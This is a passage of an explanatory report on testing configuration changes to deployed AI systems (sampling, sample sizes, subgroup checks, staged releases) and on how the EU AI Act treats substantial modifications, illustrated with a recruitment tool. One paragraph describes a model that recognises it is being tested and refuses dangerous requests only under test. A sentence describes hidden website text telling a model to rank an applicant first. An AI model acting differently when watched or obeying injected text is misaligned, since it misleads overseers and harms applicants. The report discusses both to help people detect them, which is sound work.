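The comparison only works if everything except the change stays the same, including the test software. In a small side study, Singh kept a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model unchanged and varied the test software's settings. Singh then divided the churn from each variation by the average churn from replacing the model with one of ten quantized versions. The ratios ranged from 0.836 to 1.585, so the test settings changed answers about as much as quantization did.

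The highest ratio came from a scoring rule. The program has two rules for finding the final number in a worked solution to a maths problem, and the stricter one could reject a correct answer because the model put a dollar sign before it. The same model outputs on 200 problems scored 57.5% under the lenient rule and 12.0% under the strict one.

This was an exploratory study of one small model on 200 maths problems and 400 multiple-choice questions. Larger models may well be less sensitive, and Singh has no results yet for the second planned model, so the ratios don't show how much test settings matter in general. The scoring fault is still a good reason to rerun the baseline after upgrading the test software, because a team that compares new results with old scores could mistake a change in scoring for a change in the system.

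Some quantization methods, which compress a model by rounding its weights, use a random sample of text to decide how to round them. In his main experiment, Singh compared two 4-bit methods across eight combinations of model and benchmark, using five random samples for each. In five of the eight, the better method depended on the sample. A deployer should therefore test the exact compressed file it will use, since another file made by the same method may behave differently.

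### Why random answers require repeated runs

Deployed systems often choose words partly at random, so one answer per question is a poor record of what a system does. If a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt 10% of the time, a tester who runs the prompt once has a 10% chance of seeing that answer, and one who runs it ten times has about a 65% chance.

For refusals, *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single run misclassified 7.6% of prompts as safe or unsafe, and it recommends at least ten samples per prompt before a deployment decision. Models switched between refusing and complying at an average rate of 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1, so a user who repeats a refused request may eventually get a harmful answer.

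Repeated runs also help show which individual answers have changed. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked two versions of a small Llama model 2,000 questions, ten times each. The versions had different weights, so this wasn't a test of configuration, but the measurement problem is the same. Cacioli counted a question as reliably changed if its success rate moved by more than random variation would explain. Single runs at a temperature of zero missed 179 of the 425 reliably changed questions, and 83 of the 329 questions they flagged as changed had not reliably changed.

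Three runs per question would have been enough for reasonably stable estimates in Cacioli's data. But repeating questions can't replace adding new ones. Ten answers to each of 300 questions are not 3,000 independent trials, because the repeats add no information about questions outside the set. NIST, the US standards agency, has tested generalised linear mixed models, a type of statistical model that can separate variation between questions from variation between repeated answers. On data from 22 language models and three benchmarks, this method often gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current techniques.

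### How many cases are enough

The number of cases depends on the smallest change that the tester needs to notice. Suppose the hospital's assistant gives a harmful answer in 1% of cases, and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 2%. It uses a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80% "power"). When each configuration gets its own independent set of cases, the usual formula for the number of cases per configuration is:

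n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old rate and p₂ is the new one. The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the power. With rates of 0.01 and 0.02, the square is about 7.85, the bracket is 0.0099 + 0.0196 = 0.0295, and the divisor is 0.0001, so the test needs about 2,300 cases per configuration. Many test sets are far smaller, and finding "no significant difference" on 200 cases would be almost no evidence against a rise of this size.

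Running both configurations on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed. If the results differ on 1.4% of cases, with 1.2% becoming harmful and 0.2% becoming harmless, about 1,100 cases are enough. The reduction depends on both configurations mostly failing on the same cases. If their failures were unrelated, the tester would still need about 2,300.

A small test will miss most harm, so failing to detect harm does not show that a change is acceptable. The tester should assume that the new configuration is worse by the full tolerance, and accept the change only if the results rule that out. Singh's formula for the number of questions needed is n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × d / m², where d is the share of questions on which the configurations differ and m is the tolerance. If the configurations differ on 12% of questions and the tolerance is 2 points, the test needs 1,855 questions. Halving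 the tolerance to 1 point quadruples the number to 7,420.

With these numbers of questions, a new configuration has an 80% chance of passing if its true difference from the old one is zero, and a lower chance if it is slightly worse. The numbers apply when only a loss matters. Singh also uses them for full equivalence, where the new configuration must be neither worse nor better by more than the tolerance, but they are too low for that. With 1,855 questions, the chance of passing is only about 60%, and an 80% chance would require about 2,570.

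### Subgroups and rare, severe failures

An overall gain can hide a loss for one group of users. In Cacioli's comparison, the newer Llama model scored 1.6 points higher overall and improved in economics, law and psychology, but got worse in physics. *CASPER* (2026) recommends tracking "slices", groups of related cases on which a model should perform about equally well, because single cases are too noisy and the overall average is too coarse. For the hospital, these might be long records, patients on many drugs and notes written in another language.

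Checking more slices raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent slices and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one is 64%. Kübler and colleagues account for this by taking the benchmark with the strongest evidence of a loss and simulating how strong the strongest evidence would be by chance alone across the same number of benchmarks. A hospital could do the same with its slices, but it would still need enough cases in each, so it should name the slices that matter most before the test.

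Severe failures may be too rare to appear in a test. If 1% of answers were harmful, 300 independent trials would still have about a 5% chance of containing none (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). So if 300 trials produce no harmful answers, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an assistant that answers 5,000 questions a day would give about 50 harmful answers daily. When no trial fails, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

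The trials also have to be independent. Zhao warns that 2,000 responses can contain much less information than 2,000 independent trials if they share users, conversations or retrieved documents. Three hundred answers about ten patients are closer to ten trials than to 300 if most errors come from the patients' records.

Most organisations cannot afford to have experts mark 30,000 cases for each new prompt, so they also deliberately search for severe failures, using difficult or hostile inputs. Zhao distinguishes this fault-finding from acceptance testing, which uses representative cases to estimate how often failures will occur in use. The number of faults found is a poor guide to that rate. In an old study of IBM software, about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. By Zhao's arithmetic, fixing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures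 a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

A single invented drug dose found by a hostile tester gives the hospital a reason to investigate, whatever the average. But if the tester found it after 50 deliberately confusing prompts, the hospital can't conclude that 2% of ordinary answers contain one. To estimate a rate from such results, the hospital would need to know how often such prompts occur in real use and weight the results accordingly.

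### Measures for regulators

A regulator may want a single figure for how far a system has moved from the one it assessed. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose two approaches in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The assessor can measure the change in behaviour directly or estimate it from proxies such as the computation and data used in the modification. Proxies take less work, but somebody first has to show by experiment that they predict behaviour.

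Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles for measuring a change directly. The assessor scores the original and modified models on four broad cognitive abilities and adds up the absolute differences to get the distance between them. If one ability rises by half a level and another falls by half a level, the distance is 1, even though the average stays the same.

The alternative is to compare answers to individual questions using CAPA, which is (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement). Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. If the observed agreement between two configurations is 0.9 and the expected agreement is 0.6, CAPA is 0.75. Pacchiardi and colleagues think CAPA suits narrow changes better than profiles, which capture broad ones. They recommend profiles for general-purpose models, but a hospital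 that uses a model for one task would probably learn more from CAPA. Neither measure distinguishes improvement from harm, so the hospital would still need the tests described above.

The study sets no threshold for either measure and leaves that choice to policymakers. It does not count better prompts, scaffolds or different sampling methods as modifications of the underlying model, though they may improve its performance. An assessor could still use the direct measures on such changes, since those measures depend only on outputs. Most of the proxies would be useless, because a new system prompt involves no training data or computation.

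Quantization is one of the few configuration changes with a plausible proxy for their effect, the number of bits, but Kübler and colleagues' results show how badly this proxy can fail. At 4 bits, the small Llama model lost 1.7 points, while a larger one lost 39, apparently because of a bug in the serving software.

### Releasing in stages

Before relying on a test to block bad releases, a team can plant a fault and see whether the test catches it. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes a trial on 60 cases from each of two sets of support tickets, in which a modified prompt left out key safety constraints. The share of cases that complied with policy fell by 97 and 93 percentage points, and the automatic checks blocked the release both times. They also blocked a milder change that lowered compliance by 8 points on one set and 2 on the other. Two points in 60 cases is about one case, so checks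 that strict would probably also block some harmless changes.

A change that passes should go to a small share of users first. Alibaba's team compares the new version's error rates, abnormal outputs, delays and resource use with those of the version already in service. If the new version does worse, they pause the rollout and may go back to the old one. Going back requires that the old version still be available, which a deployer can't take for granted when a vendor controls the model.

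A staged release limits how many people a bad change can hurt, but it is slow to reveal uncommon harm. If the hospital sends 1% of its 5,000 daily questions to the new configuration, it collects 50 cases a day and needs about 46 days to reach the 2,300 required to detect a rise from 1% to 2%. Someone would also have to check every answer. The first stage is therefore more useful for catching crashes and obvious errors than as a substitute for the earlier tests.

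### How these tests go wrong

A common mistake is to test cases that differ from those the system handles in use. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. The expected score is about 84% if 80% of a user's questions resemble the easier set, but about 62% if 80% resemble the harder one. A vendor's average may therefore be of little use to a hospital with a different mix of patients, even when the model and configuration are the same. In another study that Zhao cites, changing only the format of the prompt moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 points. A test with one neat version of each question can therefore miss failures that occur when busy doctors type in fragments.

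The international evaluation network NAAIMES (2026) published best practices for automated tests, but they don't cover adversarial tests of safeguards or tests of agents, for which the design of the scaffold and the test environment matters. A team that follows such guidance on a question-and-answer benchmark may learn little about an agent that can send emails.

Tolerances chosen after testing can mislead even a careful tester. Singh's audit began with a uniform tolerance of 2 points and found one claim whose test was too small. Singh then reread the audit's rules and applied a separate tolerance to each claim, based on the largest loss its source had reported. The count of such claims rose to five, fell to four after another correction, and stayed there for ten days after publication. Singh later withdrew that figure because the reported losses were results, not tolerances anyone had adopted,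 and the count returned to one. Singh had written the protocol in advance and disclosed every revision. Without that record, readers could not have known that the count depended on the choice of tolerance.

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. Test prompts are often tidier than real ones, and a simulated hospital may have implausible patients. A model that detects such clues might refuse a dangerous request during the test but comply with it in use. If this happens equally in both configurations, comparing them may still be informative, even though the test underestimates both failure rates.

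The change under test can also affect how easily the model recognises the evaluation. More reasoning gives it more opportunity to work out that it is being tested, and a new system prompt can make a test look more or less like ordinary use. The new configuration could then appear safer only because the model is better at recognising the test. Adding more cases of the same kind wouldn't help, since they would contain the same clues. A tester can reduce the problem by building cases from real requests and using the production prompt and tools, and can then compare the failure rate in testing with the rate in the first stage of the release. If failures are much more common among real users, the hospital should stop the rollout, even if the test results were good.

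## Deciding whether a high-risk system has been substantially modified in the EU

A good test shows how a change affects a high-risk system, but whether that effect calls for a new assessment in the European Union depends on how Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a "substantial modification". The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments left this definition unchanged.

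The definition can be turned into four questions:

1. Is the system high-risk, and is it already on the market or in service?
2. Did the initial conformity assessment foresee or plan the change?
3. If it did not, does the change affect compliance with the high-risk requirements?
4. Does the change modify the purpose that the assessment covered?

An unforeseen change is a substantial modification if it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose, whether or not it alters the model's weights. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment.

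### Is the system high-risk and already on the market?

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The first group covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where EU law requires a third-party assessment of the product. Many medical devices fall into this group. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives software that sorts CVs as an example.

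A provider can decide that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a preparatory task. The provider must document that judgement, and an authority can overrule it. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on classification, open for comment until 23 June (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*). The draft doesn't deal with later changes to a system that is already high-risk.

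Configuration can also make a system high-risk for the first time. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), describes a company that uses a prompt template to send CVs and a job description to a general-purpose chat system, which returns a ranked shortlist. The company has given the system a high-risk purpose, so the system needs a first conformity assessment. It is less clear whether an assessment is needed when HR staff rank candidates by hand and use the chat system only to summarise CVs or compare skills.

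Changes made before a system is on the market are part of its development and can't be substantial modifications. Staged releases are harder to classify. A vendor that sends a small share of real applications to a new version may regard this as testing, but CERRE points out that it could also count as deploying a modified system. In that case, the vendor would need the new assessment before starting the trial.

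The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The regulation also moved machinery to a separate regime, so AI in machines will mostly follow the machinery rules, which have their own definition of substantial modification.

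Many systems will already be in use on those dates without having had a conformity assessment. Under *Article 111*, the Act applies to them only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs", in which case they must meet all the high-risk rules, including the conformity assessment. Under the EU's amending regulation, if one unit was lawfully sold before the relevant date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt as long as the design stays the same.

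A recital (an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble) treats a significant design change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. The two can't be exactly equivalent, because these older systems have no initial assessment in which a change could have been foreseen. An employer that moves a slider in a recruitment tool bought in 2026 could argue that the slider was already part of the design, so the design hasn't changed. That argument would be much harder to make for a new scaffold that lets the tool contact applicants on its own.

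### Did the initial assessment foresee the change?

Article 43(4) deals expressly with systems that continue to learn after their release. According to the text in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the initial assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. For example, a recruitment tool might adjust its ranking according to which candidates the recruiters go on to interview. Its provider would have to set out beforehand what may change and within what limits. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within those limits, since anything beyond them could create risks that nobody has assessed.

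The Act has no equally explicit rule for planned changes made by a person, which include most of the setting changes discussed so far. A provider can probably still plan a range of permitted settings, because Article 3(23) excludes from "substantial modification" every change foreseen or planned in the initial assessment, whatever the type of system. Article 43(4) mentions only learning systems, but limiting advance planning to them would make that exclusion nearly redundant. CERRE also treats such planning as possible when it asks whether new scoring weights could fit within "a sufficiently broad initial conformity assessment".

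It is less clear how much planning is enough. If a passing mention counted as foreseeing a change, a provider could write "settings may vary" in its documentation and never have to reassess the system after a settings change. For learning systems, the recital on substantial modification requires the provider to have determined and assessed the changes in advance. Providers whose customers change the settings by hand should arguably meet at least the same standard. A credible plan would name each setting, give its permitted range and include evidence that the system meets the requirements throughout that range.

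Testing combinations of numerical settings can take little computation. Suppose a recruitment tool has five scoring weights and a cut-off, and the provider tests a low, a middle and a high value of each. That makes 3⁶ = 729 combinations. If the tool has already scored each application on experience, skills and so on, the software can recombine the stored scores to produce all 729 shortlists without running the model again. The provider should test intermediate values as well as the extremes, because the worst result may lie between them.

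System prompts are much harder to plan for because they have no natural range. A provider could approve a short list of tested prompts, or write one prompt with a few blanks that the deployer fills in from a menu. The plan could also allow any setting that passes a fixed set of tests and have the software reject the rest. The Commission has not said which of these would be enough.

The breadth of the plan also determines who pays for assessment, and CERRE describes choosing it as a strategic decision for providers. A provider that assesses a wide range of settings spends more at the start, but its customers can then adjust the product freely within that range. If the provider assesses only the default settings, each customer who changes them may have to work out alone whether the change is substantial.

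### Does the change affect compliance?

The relevant requirements, set out in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, cover risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. Neither involves retraining, so a provider cannot dismiss a new inference engine or scaffold just because the model is the same. A new operating system may leave every answer unchanged, but it could still make the system less secure or less reliable, and the requirements cover both security and reliability.

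The recital covers a change that "may affect" compliance, while Article 3(23) refers to a change by which compliance "is affected". Under the recital's wording, a provider would need a new assessment whenever it could not rule out an effect. But the article is the binding text, so a provider that has tested a change and found no relevant effect can reasonably record the results and continue without a new assessment. A provider that had run no tests would have little evidence to show an authority.

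"Affected" is also vague about size and direction. Suppose a provider recorded an accuracy of 91% in its assessment and set 88% as the minimum, and a new setting lowers accuracy to 90%. On a literal reading, the change has affected accuracy, which is one of the requirements. On a narrower reading, compliance is unaffected because the system still passes. The literal reading would cover almost every update, including improvements. The narrower reading is more workable, but it depends heavily on limits the provider sets itself and allows a system to get gradually worse until it reaches them.

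CERRE proposes a middle course. It suggests that official guidance treat compliance as affected when:

- a new function creates new or greater risks
- the system's performance on its main task changes significantly
- bias, robustness or interpretability changes significantly.

This proposal depends mostly on how "significantly" is interpreted, and CERRE suggests supporting the word with numerical thresholds where feasible. It also wants the definition to generally exclude routine updates. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the paper's series, and companies like these would benefit from a high threshold. CERRE's reason is still fair, since providers may delay useful improvements if each one triggers new compliance work.

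CERRE also sorts changes by whether they occur in the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards or the organisation that runs the system. It recommends that the Commission publish lists of changes that normally do and do not count as substantial modifications. EU guidance on medical device software already does this with examples and a flowchart. The table shows what such lists might look like for a recruitment tool. Its last column applies the Act's wording to changes that the initial assessment did not foresee, and is not official guidance.

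| Layer | Change | Substantial? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Routine retraining on the last twelve months of applications | Depends on whether results shift between groups |
| Model | Vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | Likely if accuracy changes much |
| System | System prompt asks for shorter explanations | Unlikely, unless recruiters need the detail to check a ranking |
| System | New tool searches the web for information about candidates | Likely, since it adds a function, data and a security risk |
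| Safeguards | Vendor removes a filter that hides names and ages | Likely, since it increases the risk of bias |
| Organisation | Recruiters stop reviewing rejected applications | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because the definition covers only "a change to an AI system", and by ending the reviews the employer has changed its own procedure but not the software. However, human oversight is one of the Act's requirements, and ending the reviews could do more harm than any new prompt. CERRE includes such changes in its typology, but a strict reader of Article 3(23) could exclude them and rely on the deployer's other duties instead.

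### Does the change alter the assessed purpose?

The Act defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The evidence for this is the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider therefore has some control over how easily a change counts as a substantial modification. If the documents describe a tool for hiring entry-level retail staff, using it to hire accountants may be a new purpose. If they describe a tool for recruitment in general, hiring accountants probably isn't a new purpose, but the provider must then show that the tool meets the requirements for that use too.

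CERRE's main example is a retailer whose tool was assessed for ranking outside applicants for entry-level jobs. The HR department then starts using it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. CERRE considers this a likely substantial modification because it adds another use from the Annex III list, new data and new functions.

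If the system uses a language model, a deployer could make part of this change by adding a sentence to the system prompt that tells the model to rate current staff as well. Even this small edit would take the system outside the purpose it was assessed for.

CERRE thinks moving a system from one Annex III use to another can be presumed to be a substantial modification. It is less sure about expanding a system's use within one listed category, such as when a retailer extends the same tool to all its vacancies without adding any data or functions.

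### A recruitment tool with new scoring weights

In the hardest of CERRE's variants to assess, the retailer changes only the settings. Its HR department uses the vendor's configuration screen to adjust how much each criterion counts towards a candidate's score and to move the cut-off for the shortlist. The code, training data and model weights stay the same, but the risks may have changed.

In CERRE's example, which has no figures, the department lowers the cut-off. Suppose instead that the department makes it stricter, and that the vendor runs the same 1,000 applications under both settings. The applicants belong to two groups, such as men and women or two age groups.

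| | Group A (600 applicants) | Group B (400 applicants) | Ratio of selection rates (B ÷ A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old settings | 120 shortlisted (20%) | 72 shortlisted (18%) | 0.90 |
| New settings | 60 shortlisted (10%) | 24 shortlisted (6%) | 0.60 |

A shorter shortlist is not a problem in itself, since the retailer may have fewer vacancies, but the cut fell disproportionately on group B. If the ratio had stayed at 0.90, the new shortlist would have included 36 people from group B instead of 24. A check on the quality of shortlisted candidates might not reveal this, because it would not count the people left out.

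The new ratio is fairly uncertain because it is based on only 24 people from group B. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.95. With ten times as many applications and the same selection rates, the interval would narrow to 0.52–0.69. The vendor should run more past applications through both settings before anyone relies on the exact figure.

The tool is high-risk, and this example assumes that it is on the market after December 2027 and has had a conformity assessment. It is less clear whether that assessment covered the change. The vendor built a screen for changing the weights and the cut-off, so it plainly expected customers to change them, but it may not have assessed the effects. If the vendor tested only the default settings, the retailer can't safely assume that the assessment covers the new ones.

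If the vendor did test a range that includes the new settings, and documented the results, the change is probably not a substantial modification, even with a ratio of 0.60. The result may still be unlawful, because the system has to meet the Act's requirements and the retailer has to obey laws against discrimination. A ratio of 0.60 at settings inside the approved range would suggest that the original assessment was too lenient or that these applicants differ from those in the vendor's tests.

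If the assessment did not cover the new settings, the next issue is compliance. The retailer could argue that the Act's explicit rules on detecting and correcting bias concern the data used to develop a system, and that those data have not changed. This argument is serious for data governance but weaker for risk management, which has to address risks to fundamental rights from the system in use. A provider that had assessed the risk of discrimination using a ratio of 0.90 could hardly say that its analysis still held at 0.60.

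EU law sets no numerical cut-off for such a ratio when deciding whether a system has been substantially modified. The retailer's figures fall on either side of 0.80, which US federal agencies adopted as a rule of thumb for hiring in 1978. A fall from 0.90 to 0.87 would be a much closer case, and the decision would depend on the limit the provider had set in its own risk assessment.

The purpose looks unchanged, since the tool still ranks outside applicants for the same jobs. But in CERRE's example, the assessment covered ranking candidates "against a defined competency profile". If the profile consists of the scoring weights, changing them changes the profile. A retailer that doubled the weight on uninterrupted employment might then be ranking people for a quality the assessment didn't cover. If the documents define the profile more loosely, as a list of relevant skills, new weights probably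 wouldn't change the purpose.

On these figures, the safer conclusion is that the change is a substantial modification unless the vendor's assessment covered the new settings. To avoid the problem, the retailer could keep the old weights and shorten the list another way, or look for settings that produce 84 candidates and a ratio near 0.90.

### When the deployer becomes the provider

Because the retailer made the change itself, it could take over the vendor's legal role. Under the rule as amended in 2026, shown on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it makes a substantial modification and the system remains high-risk, if it gives a high-risk purpose to a system that was not high-risk, or if it puts its own name on a high-risk system.

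The retailer would then have to assess the modified system, maintain the technical documentation and run a quality management system. The vendor would no longer be the provider of that system but would remain responsible for the versions its other customers use. The retailer couldn't avoid these duties by keeping the tool in-house, because Article 43(4) applies even if only the current deployer continues to use the modified system.

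Under the 2026 amendment, the original provider in this situation must supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. A provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That exception makes sense for a general chat system, but it seems unlikely to help a provider whose recruitment tool was high-risk from the start.

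A contract may not protect the retailer either. Article 25 allows for contracts that allocate duties differently, but mentions them only for a company that puts its own name on someone else's system. The vendor can do more through the product, by limiting the configuration screen to the values it has assessed or warning customers when they leave that range.

If the screen has no such limits, the vendor may never learn of the change. CERRE finds that the Act does not directly require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. The retailer could then become a provider without realising it, while the vendor continued to describe a system that the retailer no longer used.

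If the vendor had instead sent the new weights to all its customers in an update, it would still be the provider and would have to carry out any new assessment, although the effect on applicants would be the same.

### Who carries out the new assessment

A provider can usually complete a new conformity assessment without waiting for a regulator's permission, because it assesses its own system for most uses in Annex III, including recruitment, education and credit scoring. According to the EU's amending regulation, outside assessment under Annex III currently concerns only biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Even for these systems, a provider that has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards can choose to do the assessment itself.

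When a system needs outside assessment, the provider normally hires a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to do it. For biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use, the market surveillance authority does the assessment instead, according to *Article 43* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

AI in a regulated product is assessed under the procedure for that product. If a notified body must assess a medical device, that assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they apply harmonised standards. If the product contains AI, they can do this only if they have also applied standards or official specifications covering all the high-risk requirements.

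For the retailer, then, the burden of a substantial modification is testing and paperwork. A vendor with its test data and documents in order might reassess changed scoring weights fairly quickly. The retailer would probably find this much harder, because it would first have to set up the procedures that the vendor already has.

Self-assessment also has a weakness, because the same company decides whether its change is substantial and, if so, whether the changed system passes. An authority may not review that decision until later, perhaps after a rejected applicant complains.

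### How other EU rules treat software updates

The AI Act took the idea of substantial modification from EU product law, which the Commission's 2022 Blue Guide explains. According to CERRE's account of the guide, a changed product counts as new if three conditions hold. The change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the initial risk assessment did not foresee. It must also change the nature of the hazard or increase the level of risk. Finally, someone must make the changed product available or put it into service.

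The Blue Guide treats software updates as maintenance as long as they don't affect compliance. It counts a modification as substantial only if it creates a new hazard or raises the risk, a condition missing from the AI Act's definition. If the retailer restored its old settings and the ratio rose from 0.60 to 0.90, the Blue Guide would give no reason for a new assessment, because the risk would have fallen. A literal reader of Article 3(23) might still say that the change had affected compliance. The AI Act's recital describes its rule as "in line with" the established notion of substantial modification, which is a good reason to prefer the Blue Guide's result.

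The Blue Guide also limits the work of re-assessment, since the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests or rewrite documents for aspects that the change did not affect. For the recruitment tool, new scoring weights would require an updated risk assessment and new tests of accuracy and of selection rates in different groups, but not new security tests.

The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, defines substantial modification much as the AI Act does. The Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act treated an update as substantial rather than routine if it created or increased risks that the original assessment had not anticipated. According to CERRE, relevant factors included whether an update opened a new route for attackers, made a new kind of attack possible, or changed the likelihood or impact of a known risk. The Commission published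 the final guidance on 27 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*, it is non-binding and contains 67 practical examples.

The same change can be classified differently under the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. New scoring weights create no new way to attack the recruitment tool, so they would be routine under the Cyber Resilience Act, even if they made the shortlist unfair. Adding a web-search tool could be a substantial modification under both laws because it allows a new kind of attack. An applicant could put hidden text on a personal website instructing the model to rank that applicant first.

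CERRE therefore recommends borrowing the method but not the thresholds. Worked examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications would be useful for AI systems too, but they would have to cover discrimination, accuracy and human oversight as well as security.

### Standards and guidance still to come

The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that a harmonised standard on quality management for AI providers came out that month and that the other standards for high-risk systems were still in development. Once the EU's Official Journal has listed a harmonised standard, providers that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements.

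The standard is relevant to modifications because Article 17 of the Act requires a provider's quality management system to include procedures for managing them. For the recruitment tool, the procedure might specify who can approve new scoring weights, which tests they must run and where they record the result. But following a quality-management standard doesn't determine whether a particular change is substantial. That depends on Article 3(23) and on requirements such as accuracy and human oversight, for which the standards are not ready.

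Because standards are missing, some companies could also have to use an outside body to assess their AI products. A manufacturer can assess its own product only if standards or official specifications cover all the high-risk requirements. The October standard does not help meet this condition because it covers quality management, which the Act deals with separately from those requirements.

The Commission has also promised guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE described them as forthcoming in June 2026, and they do not appear to have come out by early December. Until they do, a provider has to interpret "foreseen" and "affected" itself. It should write down its reasons before the change goes live, since a market surveillance authority may later interpret those words differently.

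## Rules for general-purpose models in the EU

The retailer's recruitment tool might run on a language model that also writes software and answers medical questions for other customers. The AI Act regulates this general-purpose model separately from the tool. The Act's definition of a substantial modification covers only systems, so other rules apply when somebody changes the model itself.

### Models and systems

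Under a recital of the Act, a model becomes an AI system only when somebody adds components such as a user interface. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, call the distinction between models and systems crucial, because the Act's main duties on general-purpose models fall only on the model's provider. A company that builds a chat program on someone else's model is normally the provider of a system, and the model's developer keeps the duties that concern the model.

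This separation has an economic rationale. A flaw in a widely used model can reach every product built on it, and Hacker and Holweg argue that one developer can usually prevent the harm more cheaply than a thousand businesses acting separately. Those businesses also need information about the model that only its developer has.

Under the EU AI Act, all providers of general-purpose models must document them, with some exceptions for open-source releases. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk", must evaluate and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

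### No assessed purpose to compare with

A general chat assistant is not normally high-risk, so it has never had a conformity assessment. CERRE points out that there is therefore no assessed version to compare a changed assistant with. The provider could describe the assistant's purpose as "general help with office work", but almost any new use would fit that description.

The doubt about HR staff who use a chat system only to summarise CVs also arises in education. In another of CERRE's examples, university teachers use an AI assistant to write exam questions and sample solutions but mark the answers by hand.

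The problem gets worse when the provider adds planning and external tools. Suppose a manager asks the assistant to clear a backlog of email, and it starts sorting job applications by quality. The Article 25 rule on giving a system a high-risk purpose fits this case badly, because it assumes that somebody chose that purpose, and nobody chose to use the assistant for recruitment. CERRE wants official guidance on who is responsible in such cases.

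### The one-third line

The rules for changes to the model itself depend on who makes them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) treat a model's life as beginning with its large pre-training run. If the original provider later changes the model, including by fine-tuning or quantization, the guidelines consider the result the same model. The provider must still keep the documentation current and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing that risk.

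A company that modifies another company's model can become the provider of the modified version. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (2025) explains that this depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

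If a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for a modifier would be 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per weight for each token of text. If the model has 500 billion weights, a modifier would have to train it on more than 3.3 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. A hospital that fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of its own notes would use about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/330,000 of the threshold.

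A new system prompt, a new tool, a weaker filter and a larger token budget require no training compute, even if a deployer makes all four changes at once.

Modifiers often don't know how much computation was used to train the original model. If they can't estimate it either, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields. In the example, this fallback threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the true one. A company that used 5 × 10²⁴ operations for its modification would then count as a provider only because it lacked the developer's figure.

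A modifier that crosses the threshold has duties only for the modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), so it might add information about its new training data to the existing documentation. If the original is one of the most advanced models, the modifier must also notify the Commission within two weeks.

It is less clear whether a modification below the one-third threshold can ever make a company a provider. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the assessment as case by case, with a presumption above one third, so a smaller modification with large effects could still qualify a company as a provider. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which it defines as crossing the threshold. A company whose modification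 stays below the threshold can therefore probably expect the Commission not to treat it as a provider.

### What developers promise to do after a change

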